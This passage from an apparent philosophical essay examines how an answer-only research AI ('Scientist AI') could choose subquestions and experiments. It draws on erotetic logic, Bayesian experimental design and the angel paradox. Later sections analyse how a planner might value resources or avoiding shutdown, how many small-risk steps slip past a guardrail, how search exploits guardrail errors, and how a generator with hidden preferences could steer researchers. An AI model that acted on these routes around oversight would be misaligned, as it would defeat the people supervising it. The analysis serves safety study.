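Suppose the biologist wants to know which of genes A, B and C are active in a sample of diseased tissue. Each gene is either active or inactive, so her question has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answers. She can split it into three yes-or-no questions, one for each gene. If she learns that A is active, four answers remain. Learning that B is inactive leaves two, and learning whether C is active leaves one.

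She could instead go through the eight answers in turn, asking whether all three genes are active, then whether only A and B are, and so on. That would take up to seven queries, or about 4.4 on average if the answers are equally likely. With 20 genes there are more than a million possible answers, but 20 yes-or-no questions are still enough to find the right one.

As with the party guests, each small question is a subquestion of the large one because every complete answer to the large question also completely answers the small one. The linguist Craige Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, takes this definition from Groenendijk and Stokhof. Shan and ten Cate call this relation refinement, because the larger question makes every distinction the smaller one does.

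The definition has to concern complete answers because, as Roberts warns, entailments can otherwise run the wrong way. In *Group Inquiry*, Habgood-Coote calls Q1 a subquestion of Q2 if every complete answer to Q2 entails a *partial* answer to Q1. But either complete answer to "Is gene A active?" rules out four of the eight answers to the biologist's question, and so partially answers it. By this definition, her large question would be a subquestion of the small one. The wording is probably a slip, since Habgood-Coote's own examples run in the right direction, and changing "partial" to "complete" restores Roberts's definition.

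Three subquestions settle the biologist's question only if she gets definite answers. The Predictor gives probabilities, which are harder to combine. Suppose it gives each gene a 50 percent chance of being active. If the genes are independent, each of the eight possible combinations has a probability of 12.5 percent. If a single signal switches all three genes on together, "all three" and "none" each have a probability of 50 percent, and the other six combinations are impossible. The Predictor would give the same replies to her three queries in both cases.

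To tell these cases apart, she has to ask conditional questions, such as how likely B is to be active if A is. A full set requires one probability for A, two for B (one for each state of A) and four for C, seven in total. For 20 genes, it would require 1,048,575. She needs far fewer if most of the genes don't affect one another, but someone has to work out which connections to ask about.

### Questions that help only if you know something else

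In another of Roberts's examples, one person asks what kinds of seafood John will eat and another asks whether he is allergic to clams. The second question isn't strictly a subquestion of the first, because knowing what John will eat doesn't settle whether he has an allergy. He might avoid clams for another reason, such as keeping kosher. But the second question still helps answer the first. If he is allergic, and everyone in the conversation assumes that people don't eat what they are allergic to, clams are ruled out.

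Roberts therefore uses a looser condition for questions that people raise while pursuing another question. A complete answer to the new question, together with what the speakers take for granted, must at least partly answer the old one. Even this seems too strict for the clams example, since learning that John has no allergy doesn't show that he will eat them. She suggests that the speakers have an unspoken question in between, about why John might not eat clams.

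For the biologist, a comparable question is "Is the tissue short of oxygen?" Suppose gene A is active when, and only when, cells lack oxygen. If she knows this, she can find out whether the gene is active by asking about oxygen instead, and that question may be easier to answer. She has no reason to ask it if she doesn't know how the gene and oxygen are related.

Habgood-Coote calls a question a "casual" subquestion if it helps answer the main question, given information the inquirer can get by perception, inference or testimony, even with difficulty. Access to an answer-only system would greatly increase the number of such questions. If the Predictor's data include the link between gene A and oxygen, the biologist can get that information, so the question about oxygen is one of her casual subquestions. But she would have to think of oxygen before she could learn about the link from the Predictor.

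### Does she have to ask them?

The norms of inquiry described so far mostly forbid people from pursuing a question in certain cases, such as when they already believe the answer. Whitcomb and Millson (2023), in *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, call these "norms of restriction" and look for "norms of expansion", which would require people to take up new questions. They draw on erotetic logic, the logic of questions.

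Their main example is a man named Authades, who wonders who wrote the *Republic*. He knows that the same person wrote the *Meno*, but he doesn't wonder who wrote the *Meno*. This seems irrational, and no norm of restriction explains why, because he could put things right by wondering about more. Whitcomb and Millson's first explanation uses a relation they call resolution. Given what a person knows, question Q2 resolves question Q1 if:

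1. Q2 has a true answer if Q1 does.
2. Every answer to Q2 yields an answer to Q1.
3. What the person knows doesn't already settle Q1.

Their Resolution Norm makes it irrational to wonder about Q1 but not Q2 when, given what you know, Q2 resolves Q1. Authades can comply either by taking an interest in the *Meno* or by losing interest in the *Republic*. A biologist who knows about the link with oxygen can't rationally wonder whether gene A is active without also wondering whether the tissue is short of oxygen.

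The norm is too demanding as stated. Answering "Who wrote the *Republic*, and what is the 104th digit in the phone book?" would also resolve Authades's question, so he would have to wonder about the phone book too. Whitcomb and Millson reply with a narrower norm that applies only if no weaker question would also resolve the original one. This norm still covers the question about the *Meno* but not the one about the phone book.

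Ordinary subquestions pose a bigger problem, because answering most of them only partly answers the larger question. For example, neither answer to "Is gene A active?" settles "Which of the three genes are active?" A norm that covers such cases would have to require people to wonder about every question whose answers give at least part of the answer to their own. Whitcomb and Millson consider this norm and reject it.

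Whitcomb and Millson's objection starts with someone who wonders whether it is raining. Answering "What are all the facts?" would help her, because any complete answer includes the weather, so she must wonder what all the facts are. Knowing whether the number of grains of sand is even would help answer that question, so she must wonder about the sand too. By the same reasoning, she must either wonder about countless other trivial matters, becoming what they call an "inquiry-pump", or wonder about nothing at all, becoming a "dullard".

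The rejected norm depends on nearly the same loose relation that Roberts uses for conversations. Her relation doesn't lead to the same excess of questions because it limits which questions people may raise along the way, without obliging them to raise every one that qualifies. In her account, people's practical goals largely determine which questions they take up. Erotetic logic can show the biologist that a question would help, but so far it offers no plausible rule for which helpful questions she has to ask.

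### Nobody's obligation

Even the narrower norms fall short when only the machine has the relevant information, because they depend on what the person wondering knows. Suppose the system's data establish that gene A is active only when cells lack oxygen, and the biologist has never heard of this. Given what she knows, answering the question about oxygen wouldn't resolve hers, so she isn't irrational to ignore it. The norm doesn't apply to the system either, because it doesn't wonder about gene A. Neither is therefore obliged to connect the two questions, even though the system has the information that links them.

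One response is to count more than what she now knows. Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb, in *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, defend a norm of restriction that refers to a person's "background information". They prefer to understand this as what she knows, but they list alternatives, including what she is in a position to know. If a norm of expansion used that alternative, and if being able to query the system put her in a position to know what is in the data, the norm would bind her to the fact about oxygen. It would also bind her to every other relevant fact in the data, which is more than anyone could keep up with. Whitcomb and Millson distinguish being irrational from deserving blame, so they could call her irrational but blameless, but that seems a strange description of someone who has never heard of the link.

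Having a program look for such questions is more practical. Whether the question about oxygen resolves the one about gene A depends only on logic and the data, so a program can check it without wondering about either. But the program has to pass on the connecting fact along with the question, or the biologist won't see how the question about oxygen relates to her own.

Some questions also presuppose things she doesn't know. For example, "What is cutting off the tissue's oxygen?" presupposes that something is. Both the knowledge norm and the norm that Willard-Kyle and colleagues defend rule out adopting such a question just because a program suggested it. She first needs grounds for thinking that the tissue is short of oxygen.

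### Choosing a good next question

Jaakko Hintikka's *Socratic Epistemology* models inquiry as a sequence of questions and answers. According to Hamami's *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry meets Dynamic Epistemic Logics* (2010), Hintikka usually presented the model as a game that a scientist, the Inquirer, plays against Nature. The Inquirer starts with a theory and tries to establish a conclusion or settle a question. At each turn she either draws an inference from what she already has or asks Nature a question, typically through an observation or experiment, and adds the answer to her premises.

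Hintikka distinguishes definitory rules, which determine which moves are legal, from strategic rules, which identify good moves among the legal ones. In chess, the definitory rules include how a bishop moves, and someone who has learned only these rules doesn't yet know how to play. Hintikka thought that logicians had concentrated too much on definitory rules, which prevent mistakes, and that the study of questioning strategies was perhaps the most important opportunity his model offered. A strategy covers which questions to ask and in what order.

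The order of the questions can matter even with three genes. Suppose that gene C switches on gene B whenever C is active, and that C has an 80 percent chance of being active. If the biologist asks about C first, there is an 80 percent chance that she will not need to ask about B. If she asks about B first, she can skip the question about C only if B is inactive, since C must then be inactive too. The chance of that is at most 20 percent.

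The biologist can see that C should come first only if she knows both the connection between the genes and the probability. Hintikka makes a similar but more general point that the strategic rules for asking questions can't be separated from those for drawing inferences. This causes no difficulty in his model, because the Inquirer does both. Under the division, the biologist asks the questions while the machine draws most of the inferences. She has to choose each question but relies on the machine to work out what would follow, and she learns this only if she asks.

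Handling doubtful answers also takes strategy. Hintikka lets the Inquirer "bracket" an answer, which means temporarily setting aside that answer and everything that depended on it. If the biologist brackets the mouse study, a scaffold can easily find the forty later estimates that relied on it. It is harder to decide whether the study is doubtful enough to bracket, and a program that decided this for her would change the course of her inquiry.

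Some of the strategic skill can be automated. Hamami proposes several ways to rank the questions an inquirer could ask by their value. *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry* treats Hintikka's strategic problems as algorithmic ones. To rank questions this way, a program needs a main question to measure progress against, but it doesn't need to care about that question.

### Sixty-five hours of asking

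The simplest way to keep people in charge of the questions is to have them write every subquestion themselves. Suppose the biologist breaks her question into five subquestions, each of those into five more, and so on for four levels. The total is

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780

If she took five minutes to word each query and read the reply, she would spend 65 hours on the queries. If the system took one second per answer, it would spend 13 minutes answering them all. A fifth level would add 3,125 queries and bring her total to about 325 hours.

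This somewhat overstates the problem. Different branches often lead to the same subquestion, and some subquestions stop mattering once others are answered. Roberts models a conversation's open questions as a stack, in which each new subquestion goes on top of the question it serves. Speakers remove a question once they have answered it or found that they can't, and if they answer one lower down, they can also drop those above it. A biologist who learned early that the tissue sample was contaminated could abandon hundreds of queries.

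She can save much more by pursuing only the most promising subquestion at each level. If she writes five per level, she then needs 20 queries, which take an hour and 40 minutes, instead of 780. The saving depends on picking the right subquestion, which is the skill Hintikka had in mind. If she picks the wrong one at the first level, her remaining 15 queries may all be useless.

She could also write the first two levels herself, which would take 30 queries and two and a half hours, and leave the other 750 to a program. This seems a reasonable compromise when the details are routine, because she would still decide the main lines of the inquiry. But an important question can turn up at any level. If the link with oxygen would come up only at the fourth level, whether anyone considered it would depend on the program.

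People can therefore write every subquestion themselves in a small inquiry, but this is unrealistic in a large one. It would also lose much of the advantage of a fast system. In practice, anyone who builds an answer-only AI for research will want it, or a program around it, to generate subquestions.

### Is the Explainer already doing this?

Scientist AI's Explainer seems to generate subquestions when it proposes a statement for the Predictor to assess, such as "Mice without gene A stay healthy." Estimating the probability of a statement is much like answering whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues also allow the Explainer to arrange its statements in a chain or a branching graph. This arrangement looks a lot like a plan of inquiry, since it determines which other statements the Predictor uses when assessing each one.

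By the definitions above, most of these statements don't correspond to subquestions. In the earlier example, the health of the mice changed the probability that gene A drives the disease but ruled nothing out, so it didn't give even a partial answer. But few experimental results rule out a hypothesis with certainty, so a definition that requires this is too narrow for most science. Whitcomb and Millson suggest that probabilistic relations could replace entailment in erotetic logic. The question about the mice would then clearly help with the question about gene A.

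There is a good case that the Explainer's proposals are only steps in computing one answer. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a "computational-efficiency device". If the Predictor's estimates were perfectly coherent, the choice of statements wouldn't affect the result. The statement about the mice led to a figure of 70 percent. Suppose the Explainer had instead proposed "Most patients carry a damaged copy of gene A", that this had a probability of 0.5, and that gene A had a 90 percent chance of being responsible if it was true and a 50 percent chance if it was false. The answer would again have been

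0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

On this view, the Explainer no more directs an inquiry than someone who multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 240 and 168.

The opposing argument is that real estimates are not perfectly coherent. A trained network might estimate 70 percent when it considers the mice and 55 percent when it considers the patients' DNA. Averaging over several sets of statements reduces the difference, but the average can't explicitly include an important consideration that the Explainer never proposes. If the choice of statements made no difference in practice, there would be little point in training a model to make it. Choosing what to consider is also much of what people mean by directing a search.

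The statements can also affect what people do next if the system displays them. Two biologists could receive the same estimate of 70 percent and spend the next year on different experiments. One who sees that the estimate depends on a mouse study will probably look into the mice, while one who sees the statement about patients will probably look into the patients' DNA.

Both descriptions seem right, but they apply to different uses of the same list. While the statements are used only to compute an answer from existing data, it is fair to call them part of the computation, and choosing them poorly makes the answer less accurate. Once the list influences which data people collect, it helps direct the search, whether or not the Explainer has any goals.

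### Subquestions without goals

A program needs no goals to generate subquestions if a rule determines what those subquestions are. For example, it can mechanically turn a question about 20 genes into 20 yes-or-no questions. The Explainer's rule of including "this claim is true" whenever it deals with somebody's claim is just as mechanical.

A learned generator has more freedom, which matters for safety. The argument that Scientist AI has no room for preferences relies on each query having one correct probability, but a question has no single correct breakdown. Many sets of five subquestions may be equally good, and a generator with hidden preferences could choose among them without producing anything false. The Predictor's check on misleading hypotheses wouldn't reveal that a sensible question was chosen to draw attention away from a better one.

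How developers train the generator therefore matters. If they reward it for proposing statements that make the Predictor more accurate on a fixed dataset, its reward doesn't depend on what users do. If they instead reward it for suggestions that users follow up, they select it for its influence on people. LawZero's rule against consequence-dependent training signals forbids this second kind of reward for the Predictor, and the rule would have to cover any model that suggests questions to users.

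The generator also shouldn't commit anyone to pursuing the questions it suggests. Roberts holds that people who accept a question form an intention to answer it, which lasts until they succeed or find that they can't. Proposing a question doesn't require that intention. A scaffold may keep a list of proposed questions and work through it, and Millson points out in *Seeking Confirmation* (2020) that someone can go through the motions of inquiry without genuinely inquiring. But the case for calling the scaffold goalless weakens if it pursues its own questions as persistently as the detective pursues the bicycle thief.

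Even with a generator that meets these conditions, the person asking has to say what the answer is for. Suppose one biologist wants to design a drug that acts on gene A and another wants to develop a blood test for the disease. Both ask whether gene A is active in the diseased tissue. The first then needs to know what switches the gene on, and the second needs to know whether any of its products reach the blood. Neither subquestion is better in itself, so a system without goals can rank the right one first for each biologist only after that biologist has said what they want to do.

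## Can a system with no wish to know choose the next question?

A biologist who has said what she wants to find out still has to choose her next experiment, and in Hintikka's model of inquiry each experiment puts a question to Nature. People choose partly out of curiosity, by pursuing whatever puzzles them most, but the choice can also be calculated. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1956 how to compare experiments when the purpose is to gain knowledge. His idea became part of Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that uses probabilities to forecast how much people would learn from an experiment.

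### Expected information gain

The method needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is Shannon entropy, which for theories with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The bit is the unit of uncertainty. Two equally likely theories leave one bit. If one of them has a probability of 90 percent, 0.47 bits remain, and when one is certain, there are none.

The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left after the result:

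EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | x) H(θ | x, y)

Here θ is what the experimenter wants to learn about, x is the experiment, and the sum runs over its possible results y. The formula averages over the results because nobody knows yet which one will occur.

Suppose earlier work has ruled out gene C and left genes A and B equally likely to drive the disease. The biologist could block gene A in sick mice and see whether they recover, or check stored tissue for a high level of a chemical.

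| | Blocking gene A in mice | Measuring stored tissue |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a positive result if A is responsible** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Chance of a positive result if B is responsible** | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Probability of A after a positive result** | 90% | 60% |
| **Probability of A after a negative result** | 10% | 40% |
| **Average uncertainty left** | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| **Expected information gain** | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

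The mouse experiment should yield about 18 times as much information. A coin toss would yield none, because heads is equally likely under both theories.

This calculation doesn't require curiosity. A scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability that the mice recover, and for the probability that gene A is responsible if they do and if they don't. A few lines of ordinary code can then compute the gain.

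### Asking a model and doing the sum

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested this approach on published results in biology. Each trial started with a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. A program had to choose among 16 related experiments whose results it couldn't yet see. To forecast the results' effect, the researchers trained an open language model, which they call Ibis0, by rewarding it for accurate probabilities.

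When the program used Ibis0 to calculate the expected gain of every candidate, the first experiment it chose yielded 0.155 bits on average. When the researchers asked language models directly which experiment to run, the best model's choices yielded only 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked directly. Its forecasts were good enough to identify informative experiments, but only after someone had supplied the formula for calculating expected gain from them.

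The comparison may somewhat overstate the formula's advantage. Igoe and colleagues measured every choice with a version of Ibis0, which could favor choices based on Ibis0's own forecasts. On another measure, how quickly belief in the right conclusion rose, the formula did only slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In one of the three fields of biology, drug effects on cancer cells, the best methods of each kind were statistically tied.

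The result still bears on a common doubt about Scientist AI. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information as an agent would, so a system that can't do this will fall short. A forecaster and a formula seem to be enough to choose one experiment from a list, but people wrote the hypotheses and drew up the lists.

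### The research cycle

Bengio and colleagues proposed in the February 2025 paper to use Scientist AI for research in much this way. Their cycle has five steps:

1. From the existing data, the system forms a probability distribution over competing theories.
2. An experiment generator samples experiments, favoring those with a high expected information gain about which theory is right.
3. A guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical experiments.
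4. People carry out the remaining experiments, or simulate them.
5. The results join the dataset, and the cycle starts again.

There are too many possible experiments to list and score, so a separate neural network, the generator, learns to propose good candidates. Calculating the exact gain of every candidate while training the generator would take too long, so another network learns from made-up cases to estimate the gain. To make each case, a program picks an experiment, draws a theory from the distribution and has the system sample a result that would fit that theory.

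For example, the program might pick the mouse experiment, draw the theory that gene B is responsible, and sample the result that the mice stay sick. That result has probability 0.9 under the theory and 0.5 overall, so the case scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits. One time in ten the sampled result will be misleading, and the case scores log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32 bits. Over many cases the average is 0.53 bits, the same figure as before.

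The generator then proposes experiments with a probability that rises with the estimated gain. If the probability were proportional to the gain, the generator would choose the mouse experiment over the tissue measurement about 95 percent of the time. Sampling this way leaves some room for valuable experiments for which the estimate is too low.

The guardrail matters because a very informative experiment can also be very harmful, such as deliberately infecting people to see who falls ill. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a system might tamper with its sources of information, for example by interfering with an instrument. They propose to exclude such tampering from the set of possible experiments, and to treat the AI's own computations as outside the world that the experiments are about.

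### Resting in ambiguity

The 2025 cycle exists to find experiments that decide between theories, but the March 2026 overview seems to describe a different system. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Scientist AI "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them. They write that it has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and "no channel through which a user could instill one."

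The Predictor can supply the probabilities needed to rank experiments and still be indifferent to whether anybody runs them, just as a route planner can rank the trains to Vienna by speed without wanting to go there. The calculation depends on the system still being uncertain. If it had settled on gene A, there would be no uncertainty left to reduce, and every experiment would have an expected gain of zero.

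It is harder to say the same of the experiment generator, because its training rewards it for proposing experiments that would leave people less uncertain. This gives it a mild preference, though one learned from simulated results rather than laboratory ones. But consequence-invariant training, as Bengio and colleagues define it in the July 2026 paper, excludes even signals based on the predicted effects of the Predictor's answers. A reward for expected information gain looks like such a signal, so the generator would have to be a separate model. The March design allows this because it requires only the estimator to be neutral.

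The claim that users have no way to instill a drive is too strong if it covers the whole system. Fornasiere and colleagues say that scaffolding can easily give goals to a language model that has none. They hope to make public access safe by letting users ask only about facts, not about what agents would do. These limits would do little to stop a user from building an information-seeker, because the three queries about the mice are all factual and none mentions an agent. A user could write a program that submits such queries and commissions whichever experiment ranks highest. The Predictor would still have no drive, but the larger system would behave as if it had one.

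### Information about what?

Somebody has to choose θ, the quantity to learn about, before anyone can calculate an information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain that θ can be almost anything, such as a feature of the world, a number in a model or a future prediction. They also point out that a model may need some unknowns that nobody wants to learn about. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes these from the unknowns that people do want to learn about.

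If the biologist's laboratory could count the cells in a dish exactly, a program told to gain as much information as possible, about anything at all, would do that instead of the mouse experiment. Whether the number of cells is odd or even is as uncertain as a coin toss, so counting them would yield one bit about that question. The mouse experiment yields only 0.53 bits about the gene.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this by measuring information about the theories that explain the data. Few theories of disease predict whether the number of cells will be odd or even. However, "Which theory is right?" is also a question, and its possible answers depend on how finely someone has divided the theories.

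To see why this matters, suppose the theory that gene A is responsible comes in 16 equally likely versions, each naming a different protein through which the gene does its damage. The theory about gene B has only one version. The two genes are still equally likely, but the total uncertainty is now three bits. The biologist can choose between two experiments:

- The first shows for certain whether gene A or gene B is responsible. Its expected gain is 1 bit.
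- The second singles out one of the 16 proteins. If gene A is responsible, this is the right protein, and if gene B is responsible, it is a random one. Its expected gain is 2 bits.

A program that maximizes information about the theories will choose the second experiment, even though any result will leave gene A and gene B exactly as likely as before. Those two bits are useless to a biologist who wants to know which gene to target with a drug, but they may be more useful than the first experiment's result to one who already plans to work on gene A. The program cannot distinguish between these biologists unless θ reflects what they want.

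A designer could automate this choice too, with a program that ranks possible questions before it ranks experiments. But the program would need a standard for ranking questions, and information can't provide one, because an amount of information is defined only relative to a question. The standard could come from people's stated aims or from a forecast of what they would find valuable. In both cases, people's interests would determine the ranking. Fornasiere and colleagues think human research is rightly shaped by the questions and interests that affect people's lives.

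### Costs, stakes and stopping

Even with θ fixed, the experiment with the highest expected gain may not be the one to run. Suppose the mouse experiment costs $50,000 and takes a year, while the tissue measurement costs $500 and takes an afternoon. The measurement yields more than five times as much information per dollar, but very little in total. Choosing between them requires deciding how much money, how much time and how many mouse lives a bit of information is worth. Igoe and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that all experiments cost the same.

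Stakes create a bigger gap between an experiment's expected information gain and its importance. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a drug that blocks gene A causes fatal heart failure in most patients. An experiment that settled the question completely would have an expected gain of only 0.08 bits, less than a sixth of what the mouse experiment offers, because there is so little uncertainty to remove. Almost anyone would still want the heart experiment done before patients received the drug.

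Measuring knowledge in bits is a choice of what to value. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that expected information gain is the value of an experiment under one rule for scoring forecasts, the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. Raising that probability from 1 to 2 percent adds as much to her score as raising it from 50 to 100 percent. A biologist who will start a drug trial only if she is at least 95 percent sure has good reason to value the second improvement far more.

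Designers can replace information with a different measure of value, as Rainforth and colleagues note. A program can then choose experiments by that measure without wanting anything, but someone has to supply the measure, for example by specifying how bad a death is compared with a year's delay.

The calculation also gives no reason to stop if experiments are free, because expected information gain is never negative. Suppose the biologist is already 99 percent sure that gene A is responsible. Repeating the mouse experiment would still have an expected gain of about 0.025 bits, nearly as much as the tissue measurement had at the start. She may decide that 99 percent is enough, or keep going because thousands of patients will take the drug.

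### Planning several experiments ahead

So far each experiment has had a value of its own, but some experiments are worth running only because of what they make possible later.

Suppose a supplier sends the biologist two unmarked vials, one with a compound that blocks gene A and the other with a compound that blocks gene B. Blocking the responsible gene always cures the mice, and a sealed letter identifies the vials. Finding out which vial cures the mice yields zero bits about the gene if she doesn't know what the vial contains. Opening the letter alone also yields zero bits. Doing both yields a full bit, which settles which gene is responsible.

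A program that always picks the experiment with the highest immediate gain would measure stored tissue, for 0.03 bits, instead of using the vials or the letter. Two such measurements would gain about 0.06 bits. Rainforth and colleagues call this approach greedy and myopic. Newer methods avoid it by training a neural network in advance, on simulated experiments, to choose a whole series of experiments that maximizes the total gain. The trained network then picks each real experiment almost instantly, taking the earlier results into account.

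The critic on LessWrong has a stronger case here. Rainforth and colleagues show that choosing a series of experiments amounts to a standard reinforcement learning problem with information as the reward, and some researchers use reinforcement learning to solve it. Bengio and colleagues propose their cycle as an alternative to reinforcement-learning agents in scientific discovery, but it scores experiments one at a time. Extending it to whole series would introduce something close to the training they hoped to avoid, although the rewards could still come from simulations.

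A long-term planner would open the letter because of what it could learn afterward. For the same reason, it might value a larger budget, control of more laboratory equipment, or not being switched off. A greedy program has no such reason, since a bigger budget provides no information about gene A. Its shortsightedness wastes experiments but also removes much of the incentive to acquire resources.

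People can make up for some of the waste. If the biologist notices that the vials and the letter belong together, she can enter them as a single experiment, which the formula scores at one bit and ranks first. But she has to make the plans that the machine scores, and planning is manageable for pairs but harder for a program of twenty experiments.

### When nobody is in the loop

People run the experiments in the 2025 cycle. A scaffold could instead send instructions to an automated laboratory, add the results to the next query, and repeat the cycle.

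Parts of this already exist. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system for psychology experiments that runs on one of Google's Gemini models. It starts with a few rival models of how people think. AI agents propose material to show participants, and the system picks the items expected to give the most information about which model is right. An agent then puts the experiment online and recruits people through Prolific, a service that finds study participants. The system uses their answers to update the probability of each model, and in a second loop it criticizes and revises the models themselves.

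If the biologist's scaffold worked like this, its agency would be hard to locate in any one part. The Predictor contains a lot of knowledge about genes but has no preference among outcomes. The formula ranks outcomes by how much uncertainty they leave but contains no knowledge of biology. The software that orders mice can spend money but doesn't choose what to order. Joined in a loop, they have the three components that Fornasiere and colleagues use to define an agent: intelligence from the Predictor, a goal from the formula, and the means to act from the ordering software.

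So the loop is an agent to some degree, even though the Predictor is not. The July paper leaves any agency to the scaffold and requires every choice a scaffold makes to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. The formula for expected information gain should be easy to audit because it fits on one line, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a neural network. But an auditor can't tell from the formula alone which experiments the loop will choose.

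The harm check is also weaker in a loop. Suppose the guardrail blocks any experiment that raises the log-odds of some disaster by 0.15 or more, and the scaffold runs 50 experiments that each raise them by 0.1. Every experiment passes, but if the increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.5 percent. Bengio and colleagues recognize that steps may be acceptable individually but not together. They suggest setting a fixed limit on the total risk across all the system's steps, but leave the details to later work, and they say their theorem doesn't cover the safety of agentic scaffolds.

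Choosing the best of many candidates can make a guardrail's errors more dangerous. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, published in May 2026, Bengio warned that a goal-seeking system trained separately from its guardrail could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. A scaffold that searches thousands of experiments for the highest gain could run into such errors without learning to look for them. If dangerous experiments are often informative, its top-ranked experiments will tend to include those whose danger the guardrail has missed. Bengio proposes training the goal-seeking part and the guardrail together, as one network, and keeping the goal-seeking part away from actions whose risks the guardrail is unsure about. The agentic version of Scientist AI that he plans would choose actions by having the Predictor estimate how likely each one is to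 achieve the user's goal safely.

Taking people out of the loop also removes anyone who might notice that the question is wrong. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian experimental design can go badly wrong when none of the theories being considered is true. Suppose gene D causes the disease, and blocking gene A cures the mice half the time for some unrelated reason. After ten recoveries and ten failures, the probabilities assigned to genes A and B being the cause are back at 50 percent each. The formula gives the next mouse experiment an expected gain of 0.53 bits, the same as for the first, so the scaffold chooses the mouse experiment again.

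Under either theory, an even split in 20 experiments would happen only about six times in a million. A biologist who saw those results would probably suspect that neither gene was responsible. A program could make the same check, and the loop in *auto-psych* that revises its models is an attempt at something similar. But a scaffold that only maximizes information about "gene A or gene B?" will not look for gene D, and will keep running experiments on the same question until the budget runs out.

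## Can people ask the machine what to ask?

A scaffold that keeps testing genes A and B will never reach gene D, so a biologist who suspects she is on the wrong track might ask the machine what she should be asking. Philosophers have studied a version of this request that can fail even though the one who answers knows everything and never lies.

### One question for an angel

Markosian (1997), in *The Paradox of the Question*, tells a story about an angel who visits a conference of the world's leading philosophers and offers to answer any one question truthfully. They have a day to choose. Some suggest asking whether to check a car's oil when the engine is hot or cold, but others don't want to waste the chance. They would like to know what the best question is and what its answer is, but that makes two questions. If they ask only for the answer to the best question, they might hear "seven"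 and have no idea what it means. At the last minute a young logician proposes asking for both as a pair:

Which pair consists of the best question for us to ask, followed by the answer to it?

The angel replies that it is the pair of the question they have just asked and the answer he is now giving. Then he disappears. Markosian leaves readers to work out what went wrong.

In *On the Paradox of the Question*, Sider (1997) argues that the angel's reply was false. He judges a question by how much its answer would benefit humanity. If the reply were true, the logician's question would be the best one, and its answer would be this useless reply. But the philosophers would have done better to ask about the oil, so the logician's question can't be the best.

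The logician's question might still be a good one. Suppose the best question is how to end world hunger. The true reply to the logician is then a pair containing that question and its answer. The philosophers would learn everything they would have learned by asking how to end hunger, and also that this was the best question to ask. This creates a new difficulty, because the logician's question then seems at least as good as the supposed best one.

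Sider tries asking for *one of* the best questions and *one of* its answers, and finds what he calls the real paradox:

- If this new question is among the best, the angel could truthfully answer with the question itself and a useless reply. Asking directly about hunger carries no such danger, so the new question isn't among the best after all.
- If it is not among the best, the danger disappears. Any true reply has to contain an excellent question and its answer, which makes the new question as good as the best.

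Sider doesn't know how to resolve this. If he met the angel, he would ask which true proposition people would benefit most from being told.

Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011), in *The Paradox of the Question*, suggest that there may be no best questions, just as there is no largest number. They also deny that Sider's question is unusually dangerous, because any question can get a true but useless reply. An angel who hears "Who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*?" can truthfully say "My favorite author" if that is Mark Twain. To prevent this, Wasserman and Whitcomb look for a question to which an unhelpful reply would be false, so that an honest angel couldn't give one. Their first attempt is roughly "What is something such that your telling us about it would benefit us as much as anything you could tell us?"

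This is ingenious but a bad model for an answer-only system. The angel has to choose his words for their effects on his listeners, which is what the designers of non-agentic AI want to prevent. Sider's preferred question also requires him to do this. A scaffold could imitate the angel by collecting a hundred possible messages, having the Predictor estimate how much each would help the biologist, and showing her the one with the highest estimate. The Predictor would still only be answering questions, but the scaffold would be selecting messages for their influence on her.

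In *The Best Question*, Varzi (2001) would ask the angel for every question the philosophers could pose, paired with its correct answers, rather than for a single truth. Each would have to be stated in a limited number of words from a fixed vocabulary. The angel would list the most beneficial pairs first, because people might accidentally blow up the planet within a year unless they learn some particular fact.

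Whoever ranked a list of all true sentences would decide what a reader learned from it, because she could only ever read the top. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 10⁴⁰ strings of up to ten words. If only one in a billion billion of these were a true sentence, reading the true ones at one per second would take more than 300 trillion years.

### When she can ask again

The biologist is better off than the philosophers because she can ask as often as she likes. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter applied the paradox to an AI, and another replied that allowing several questions "completely changes the game." With two questions, the philosophers could have asked which question was best and then asked it. If the answer was "seven", they could have asked what there were seven of.

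Asking again doesn't settle what "best" means because, as Wasserman and Whitcomb point out, the quality of a question presumably depends on the asker's interests. The angel is supposed to know what would benefit humanity, but the Predictor can't accept the question "What should I ask next?" The biologist has to turn it into statements, such as "Testing gene D would lead to a treatment sooner than testing gene A again," and so she supplies the standard herself. A colleague who mainly wants to understand the disease would enter a different statement and might get a different recommendation.

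A convenient interface could remove this safeguard. Suppose the biologist asks "What should I ask next?" and a program turns her question into statements about which experiment would lead to the most-cited paper. She will then get advice that serves a goal she never chose, and she may not notice.

She can submit a thousand queries in an afternoon, but her laboratory may have money for only three large experiments a year. When she chooses those experiments, she is closer to the philosophers' position, because a bad choice wastes months of her time.

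### Holding every question and choosing none

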